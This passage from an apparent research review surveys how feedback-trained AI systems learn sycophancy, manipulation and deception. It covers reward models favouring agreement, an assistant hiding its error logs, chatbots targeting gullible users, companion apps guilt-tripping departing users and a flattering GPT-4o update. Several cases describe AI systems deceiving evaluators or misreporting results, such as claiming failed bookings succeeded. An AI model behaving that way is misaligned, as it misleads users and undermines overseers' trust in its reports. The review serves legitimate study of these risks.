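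where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the learned reward and $\eta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 73% of the time, so under the logit formula its reward is one unit higher. With $\eta = 1$, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with $\eta = 3$ it agrees 83% of the time. If the original model had never agreed, the trained model would never agree either.

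The reward model treats the raters' liking for agreement as a preference to satisfy. But the reward does not always favour agreement when most raters do, because it reflects how strongly raters prefer one reply as well as how often. If they favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs of replies out of ten and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average reward is higher for correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory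 predicts.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one unit would bring agreement back to 20%. Because the original model is the baseline, the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the model had already learned from its training text. The method also requires software that can reliably detect agreement, even when a reply only implies it.

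### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who does not favour flattery can still reward the wrong behaviour if she cannot see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The rater reads only the log. If a package does not appear in the log, she cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

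Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the rater, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to fix. Skipping the package is worth 0. The value she assigns to hiding errors depends on how likely she thinks it is that a silent log conceals a failure:

| Assistant's policy | True value | Apparent value if she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely | Apparent value if she thinks it is 90% likely |
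|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Training on the ratings of the more trusting rater teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that, compared with a reference policy, a policy looks better to the rater and makes her overestimate its results more. A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

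Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If RLHF settles on a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not look best to the rater, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one.

The rater in this model can be misled because she has a wrong belief about the system. If she knew that the assistant always tried to install the package and always hid its errors, she would read every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater is a perfect Bayesian and knows the system's policy, apparent and true values are equal on average. The customer in Acemoglu and colleagues' model loses money because of a similar mistake about the platform.

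A developer could also correct for what the rater believes. In three of four small simulated tests where standard RLHF failed, a version that was given the rater's beliefs found the best policy. In the fourth, even a system with a perfect model of the rater could not infer what she wanted from her ratings, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. This is a milder form of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour.

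### Do models learn to convince rather than to be right?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about a long story and to write programs. Then 35 people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly.

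| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Their wrong answers became more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read but more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the original models' work, or slightly more, so laziness does not explain the evaluators' errors.

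The results in the first two rows are in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

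Chandna and colleagues retested only the second row, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but did not rerun that training. In Lang and colleagues' model, the repair let the rater see more of what mattered, and here being right became the easiest way to earn approval. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about RLHF when the system cannot find the right answer and the judges cannot check it than about RLHF in general. Such cases may become common as AI systems take on work that people find hard to evaluate.

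### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings instead. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training already made it behave acceptably almost all the time. A second language model simulated the users and supplied the ratings. Each round of training made the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that users rated especially highly and less likely to give the kinds they rated especially badly.

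The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, each of which gave the simulated users a different reason to reward bad behaviour:

| Conversation | Why bad replies earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Some users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
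| Advice on a risky choice | Users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the chat more highly | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Users liked hearing their own views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking case closely matches Lang and colleagues' model. The advice case is the closest to an induced preference shift, because the language model earns its reward by first changing what the user does and how she feels. Williams and colleagues consider the feedback in the advice case unrealistic as a picture of all users, but think it plausible for a minority.

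Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would still learn to encourage harmful behaviour if only a minority of users were vulnerable. In the therapy conversations, they made only 2% of users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest gave sensible ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Its replies showed the same split when two conversations differed only in the user's character traits. It could still pick out the vulnerable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

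This comparison is unusually direct evidence that a system exploits a weakness, because it shows how the system behaves without the weakness. The harm is easy to recognise, since hardly any welfare standard would approve of encouraging a relapse. But the researchers decided how the gullible users would rate replies, so the experiment shows that training can find a small exploitable group but doesn't show how many real users belong to one.

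Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model did not have to plan far ahead. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour, with limited success. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting this behaviour. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, because the tests did not include the cues that triggered its behaviour.

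The second attempt used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking conversations, training with the filter led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was apparently because the filter detected lies more easily than discouraging questions.

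Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful replies as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. If this reasoning were sincere, Noggle's 1996 account, which judges manipulators by their own ideals, would often not count the replies as manipulation. Williams and colleagues are more cautious, because the reasoning a language model writes may not be what produces its reply.

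### Later training experiments

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the approval of an audience instead of an individual user. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between competing versions. Training on the winning versions increased sales, votes and engagement. It also increased the average rate of harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of language model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

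Some of these increases are large only in relative terms. The rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts it fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, so competition for attention does not always increase disinformation. To check the simulated audience, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions from one model, and the participants preferred the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons. This shows that training made the descriptions more appealing to real people, but not that misrepresentation was the reason.

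One of the two training methods also taught the language model to predict what the audience would think of each message, which gives the system something like a model of humans. On average, this method made the messages slightly more successful than training only on the winning messages. Its effect on harmful content was similar to the other method's on average, but varied between models and tasks.

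*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) follows Williams and colleagues' design more closely. It trains on satisfaction scores from therapy conversations and varies the proportion of biased users. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning over several turns to make dialogue less deceptive.

Ratings can also go wrong without anyone being misled. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trained a small language model on simulated users who reacted as people do, sometimes by thanking it and giving up. Software inferred from these reactions whether each attempt had succeeded. In three runs out of five, the software classified one to three polite goodbyes as successes on the first night of learning, and performance collapsed and never recovered. One user had asked for loafers, received nothing, and thanked the system for its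 effort. At least 96% of what the model learned in those runs came from failed attempts. A developer who trains a system on users' reactions therefore needs a model of how users express disappointment, even if the system never tries to influence them.

### A flattering chatbot and a perfect reasoner

In these experiments, the real or simulated raters have some weakness. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot's flattery could make even a perfect reasoner confident in a false belief.

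In their example, vaccines are safe, but a user is unsure whether they are. In each round she states an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities equal to her current beliefs. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the correct answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong one. She knows these probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule, but she assumes that the chatbot picks which piece to report at random.

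Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one report of danger raises her belief in danger to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, she is over 99% sure of danger.

If the chatbot always flatters her and can invent evidence, it confirms whatever she says. If it has to tell the truth, it can still flatter her by choosing the more agreeable of the two pieces of evidence. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, both pieces point to safety 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, at least one piece points to danger, and the chatbot truthfully reports it.

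| Chatbot | Reports danger when she says "dangerous" | Reports danger when she says "safe" | Chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Flattering but truthful | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| Flattering and free to invent | 100% | 0% | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the conversation can go on indefinitely.)

If $b$ is her belief in danger, the truthful flatterer's next report points to danger with probability 0.64$b$ + 0.16(1 − $b$), which exceeds one half once $b$ is above about 71%. Beyond this tipping point, true reports tend to push her further from the truth. The chatbot would have flattered the opposite opinion just as readily, so it is not trying to convince her of anything.

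Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations with a chatbot that flattered users only some of the time. Even when it invented or selected evidence to flatter them in just one round in ten, users became 99% sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than one that flattered the user, so false information alone does not explain the result.

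They then told the user that the chatbot might flatter her, and had her estimate how often it did while she learned about vaccines. This greatly reduced the danger but did not remove it. A chatbot that could invent evidence still put her at greater risk than an impartial one if it flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the flattery was too obvious to mislead her often. A truthful flatterer misled her more effectively than one that invented evidence, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, she can know how the other side operates and still sometimes reach the conclusion that suits it.

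However, this can happen only rarely to a user whose expectations about chatbots are accurate. Bayes' rule implies that, averaged over the chatbots she might meet, she will become 99% sure of the falsehood at most about one time in a hundred, whatever the chatbots do. The risks of 15% and 50% in the table arise because the user wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. Small risks still matter for widely used software, since one extra case per thousand users would affect a million people if the software had a billion users.

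A user can therefore be harmed without making any error in weighing evidence. If the unbiased person in the earlier formula for $M$, the loss through a bias, also trusts the chatbot, she suffers the same harm as the user, so $M$ is zero. To count this harm as exploitation, a modeller would have to treat the user's trust as the weakness. That is reasonable if the user could easily have known not to trust the chatbot, but less reasonable if the company presented it as neutral.

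Chandra and colleagues regard their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a flatterer. This is doubtful for the uninformed user, because someone who ignores chatbots would never spiral, and someone who under-reacts to everything chatbots report, like Pan and colleagues' shopkeeper, would spiral more slowly.

### Benchmarks that count tactics

Benchmarks of manipulative dialogue usually start from a list of tactics rather than a formal model of the person. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest, sorts 15 tactics into three groups. The first group targets beliefs and includes fabrication and false claims of authority. The second targets emotions and includes flattery, false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. The third consists of strategic moves such as bluffing or feigning weakness. The first two groups correspond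 roughly to weaknesses in the person, while the third describes what the system conceals.

Yue and colleagues tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a retirement investment or asking for emotional support. GPT-4o played a user with a written personality and particular vulnerabilities, and after four turns another copy of GPT-4o scored each tactic from 0 to 10. Flattery was among the most common tactics. The models used vague or slanted descriptions but never flatly denied facts, perhaps because ordinary safety training discourages it.

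The benchmark also scores how well the simulated user kept her independent judgement. This score was lower when the judge found more manipulation, with a correlation of −0.89. Fabrication and false authority were rare, but an extra point for either went with a larger loss of independence than an extra point for most of the common tactics. The same judge produced both sets of scores, so part of the correlation may arise because the judge inferred a loss of independence from the manipulation itself. One tactic, strategic sandbagging, went with more independence, although it adds to the total manipulation score like any other.

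Researchers can use the list to compare many language models with few resources and to see how instructions change their behaviour. Instructions to steer users or keep them talking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail, while instructions to respect users' autonomy lowered both. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user's independence hardly changed under either kind of instruction.

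But without a model of how the person reasons, a score for false urgency does not show whether the user was impatient, whether the pressure affected her choice, or whether it harmed her. The score can also count a true warning about a deadline as a manipulative tactic, and miss flattery that uses only selected true facts. GPT-4o's portrayal of a vulnerable person is a kind of human model, but nobody can directly measure that person's bias or set it to zero.

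Google DeepMind's study with human participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separates *propensity*, how often a language model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how much it changes people's beliefs and actions. A benchmark with simulated users can measure propensity but provides only a guess at efficacy. Such a benchmark could better measure exploitation by running each scenario twice, as Williams and colleagues did, with users who differ only in the vulnerability, and scoring the difference between the replies.

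## Evidence from deployed platforms and chatbots

Field studies observe people who use a system for their own reasons. However, researchers can seldom see how the company trained the system, and they cannot remove a user's bias to see what she would have done without it. Each study therefore estimates only part of what the formal models describe.

### Time lost to poor self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much social media use results from self-control problems. In their experiment, temporary incentives to cut down had effects that outlasted the incentives, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. People also used social media much less when they could set limits on their future screen time. This suggests a lack of self-control, because people who trusted themselves to stop would not need such limits. Allcott and colleagues interpret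 these results through an economic model and conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the estimate, as about one third, in a policy brief that draws on their own experiment.

The figure corresponds roughly to the share of clips that only the impulsive self wants in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It comes from comparing what people did with what the economic model predicts they would have done with perfect self-control, so a different model might give a different figure. The experiment also suggests that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. If so, some may end up worse off than if they had never opened the app, unlike the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

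The estimate doesn't show how much of the problem the platforms cause, since people also overuse things that no algorithm selects. It also depends on giving what people want when they set a limit priority over what they want when they later try to break it, and Bernheim and Rangel argued that choices alone cannot justify that priority.

### Ranking and what people say they want

To isolate an algorithm's contribution, researchers need to compare its feed with another feed for the same person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person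 followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

Twitter's internal tests had shown that its engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But the tweets it chose scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed on what people said they wanted. Its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower and were much angrier. Overall, the ranking favoured tweets that were hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

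The study estimates the gap between what the platform maximises and one possible welfare standard, users' stated preferences. The baseline already reflects whom each person follows, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference. The political result is consistent with the ranking exploiting an impulse to react to provocation, but the study did not measure that impulse separately. People's answers may also partly reflect what they think they ought to want.

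Stated preferences are also an awkward welfare standard because following them can reduce people's exposure to the other political side. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

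### Do feeds change opinions?

Milli and colleagues recorded people's reactions at one moment, so their study cannot show a lasting change in what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change by randomly assigning American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

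Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would move someone in the middle past about 5% of other people. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The researchers detected no change in party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

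This experiment is the closest field estimate of an induced preference shift, with the chronological feed as the baseline. Random assignment separates the effect of the feed from natural change, because both groups lived through the same seven weeks of news. The experiment doesn't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons or whether X gained from the change. The algorithm increased engagement, but it might have done so just as well without affecting anyone's politics, in which case there would be no control incentive.

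Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, probably because the algorithm had changed which accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that a person who has changed cannot change back, and this result suggests that some changes are at least slow to reverse. But Gauthier and colleagues did not randomise which feed people had used before the experiment, so people who started on different feeds may also have differed in personality.

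The result also complicates the comparison on Twitter. If an algorithm affects whom people follow, a long-time user's chronological feed is not the feed she would have had without the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not account for this.

It may also explain some earlier null results. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. Such an experiment could miss an effect that the algorithm had already caused and that persisted after its removal. A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no sign that these sources were polarising them.

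Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether more slanted recommendations change political attitudes. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of the experiments, people chose up to five videos in a session. After each video, some saw three recommendations from the same side and one from the other, while the rest saw two of each. The fourth experiment assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes.

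These effects are much smaller than the simulations might suggest. The comparison is loose, because simulated clicks are not opinions. Still, if real people reacted against opposing views as strongly as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers do, the balanced recommendations should have hardened views noticeably, because they included more opposing videos. If people instead grew fonder of whatever they saw, as Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers do, the slanted recommendations should have had the larger effect. Liu and colleagues' results give little support to either reaction being that strong, although opposite reactions in different people could have cancelled out.

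The null result leaves open whether a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement would change people's opinions. The experimental recommendations were not trained to increase engagement by changing viewers, and each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. If 2% of viewers shifted their opinions by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which even an experiment of this size could easily miss.

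### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, this would amount to raising the reward for agreement.

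Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Comparing users with and without an update can separate its effect from other changes in how people use a chatbot. But this comparison was a poor way to tell flattery from good service, because it scored the model partly by the same kind of approval that had helped to train it.

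The episode shows that a flattering model can pass a company's checks, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ratings alone. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no figures for how often the model flattered people or how many it harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who later regret the flattery, but not those who, like the converted Bob, remain satisfied.

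### Keeping people who say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how the apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats with six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to a goodbye used emotional tactics to prolong the chat, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

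The audit shows how often the apps use these tactics with a simulated user, but not why. A company might have designed the replies, training for engagement might have favoured them, or the language model might have learned clinginess from human writing. These cases could be classified differently under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it depends on whether the user's response benefits the system.

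To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or a message taken from the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to stop using the app, out of 100 |
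|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

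The extra time probably didn't reflect better service. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than after a polite farewell. In a sample of people who wrote back after the manipulative replies, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, so some apparently stayed to avoid being rude to the software.

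Random assignment separates the effect of the replies from people's general willingness to chat. But participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so their goodbyes are weaker evidence of a wish to leave than a real user's would be. The delay was also short, and the experiments did not test whether such delays add up over months of use.

The table's last column suggests that users' displeasure would not protect them from the most effective tactic. A company that tracked departures might learn to avoid pleas and threats, but it would have little reason to give up the hint. When the researchers asked, people did recognise the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

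### Harmful patterns in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, estimates how often real conversations carry a risk of disempowerment. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such conversations.

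The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against her own values, such as regret at having sent a message Claude had written. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

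Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, and less often by making things up. Users often built on Claude's agreement and made larger claims as the conversation went on. This resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues modelled. It is far rarer than in their example of a chatbot that always flatters, partly because many people use Claude for software work.

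The study has no baseline, so it cannot separate Claude's influence from what would have happened anyway. For example, someone who tells Claude that her colleagues are spying on her may have believed it for years. Harmful patterns also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed people's behaviour or different people had started leaving ratings.

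About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This gives some idea of how many people a system might learn to exploit. Williams and colleagues had to assume a number, and made 2% of their simulated users vulnerable. But the two figures measure different things, because a person in crisis does not necessarily reward harmful advice.

The ratings provide more direct evidence about the incentive. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. People whose beliefs had changed seemed content with the result. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have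 rated a less agreeable chatbot.

Anthropic's training does not simply follow such ratings. The researchers tested a reward model on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies, so on this test the reward model neither showed the apparent bias in users' ratings nor corrected the chatbot's existing behaviour.

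## Where the formal definitions and the philosophical criteria disagree

Four formal definitions are precise enough to test on examples:

- *Exploited user tampering.* The system learned a different policy from the one it would have learned if its actions could not change what the user wants later.
- *Influence relative to a baseline.* The person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.
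- *Welfare loss through a bias.* The system harms the person more than it would harm someone without her bias, so $M$ is above zero.
- *Causal deception.* The system intentionally causes a person's decision, and the person believes something false that the system does not believe.

Some of these are not meant to capture the whole of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues define influence of any kind, and in their 2023 paper they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. But all four have served as tests for undesirable influence, so it is worth knowing how they classify the same six cases:

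- *Warning.* A health app that earns reward for smoke-free days shows a smoker a true but frightening picture of a diseased lung. She wants cigarettes less the next day.
- *Guilt trip.* A companion app that earns reward for minutes of chat answers a goodbye by saying how lonely it will be. The user feels guilty and stays a little longer.
- *Tutor.* Software that earns reward for completed exercises gives a pupil puzzles that leave her with a taste for mathematics.
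- *By-product feed.* A feed trained only to win the next click shows a reader a lot of celebrity news. She grows fonder of it, but training never rewarded the feed for that.
- *Helpful framing.* A medical chatbot has learned that a patient refuses treatments when she hears about deaths. It tells her that 90% of patients survive, instead of that 10% die, and she accepts a treatment that is good for her.
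- *Sycophant.* A chatbot trained on approval agrees with whatever a user says about vaccines. She weighs its reports correctly but takes it to be impartial, and becomes sure of a falsehood.

| Case | Exploited tampering | Influence | Loss through a bias | Causal deception | Philosophical accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Yes | No | No | Divided |
| Guilt trip | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Mostly yes |
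| Tutor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly no |
| By-product feed | No | Yes | Depends | No | Divided |
| Helpful framing | No | Yes | No | No | Divided |
| Sycophant | No | Yes | No | Depends | Divided |

In the last column, the guilt trip is the clearest case of manipulation because it applies pressure. The by-product feed and the sycophant both look manipulative on Klenk's view, since neither system's choices depend on whether they reveal reasons to the user. Accounts that require intent would probably not count the feed as manipulative. Users disagree about sycophancy too. Chandra and colleagues quote a research participant who had noticed the sycophancy and described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

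### Reasons for the verdicts

The tampering test flags the tutor and the warning but not the guilt trip, which is nearly the reverse of what most people would say. The tutor and the warning both work by changing what someone wants later. If the lung picture could not affect tomorrow's cravings, the health app would have no reason to show it. The guilt trip works at once, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, an action's effect on the user's next response does not pass through her later interests. A companion app that could never change those interests would therefore still learn to plead. For the same reason, the test does not flag the helpful framing or the sycophant's flattery.

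This verdict depends on how finely the modeller divides time. If the plea and the user's reply fall in separate steps, her guilt changes her before the reward, and it might count as tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether emotions count as well.

The feed passes because it has no incentive to change its reader, but engineers can misjudge incentives if they draw the wrong diagram of a system. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward each action will bring. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if a diagram shows these as two agents, Everitt and colleagues' graphical test suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings. Yet the system as a whole seems to have one. The paper proves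 that a modeller can treat the pair as a single agent whose utility is the reward, which explains the system's apparent incentive.

The influence test flags all six cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Two of these results depend on counting beliefs as part of a cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues count them because of the limits of current methods, but they think it is strange to call a new belief about the world a change in someone's reward function. If a better method left beliefs out, the sycophant would no longer count as influencing its user, and the helpful framing might not either.

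Under the welfare test, the helpful framing is not manipulation. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to the patient, and the baseline is telling her that 10% of patients die. With the baseline framing, she would refuse and get nothing, while someone without the framing effect would accept either way. So $M = (0 - 10) - (10 - 10) = -10$, which means the chatbot has used her bias to help her. This result assumes that only her health counts. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that even beneficial manipulation could be seen as harmful because it supersedes autonomy or deliberation. If the welfare standard gave enough weight to deliberation, the helpful framing would count as manipulation.

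In the guilt-trip example, suppose the user loses 1 if she stays and 2 if she leaves with a bad conscience. She stays. Someone immune to guilt would leave and lose nothing, so $M = 1$ if her guilt is a bias. If guilt is a normal part of being considerate, an unbiased person would also feel guilty and stay, so $M = 0$. The by-product feed raises the similar question of whether growing fond of familiar things is a bias, and also whether the reader's new taste is worse than her old one.

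Deception requires a false belief. The companion app deceives a user who thinks it will be lonely, but not one who knows it won't be and stays out of politeness. Even the lung picture could deceive if it led the smoker to overestimate her risk and the app acted on the correct figure. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that the causal definition covers true statements and strategic omissions as well as lies.

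The sycophantic chatbot is harder to classify. It intends to win the user's approval. Anything she may do as a result, such as cancelling a vaccination, is a side effect, and Ward and colleagues do not count side effects as intended. Whether the chatbot meets the intention condition therefore depends on which of the user's decisions we examine.

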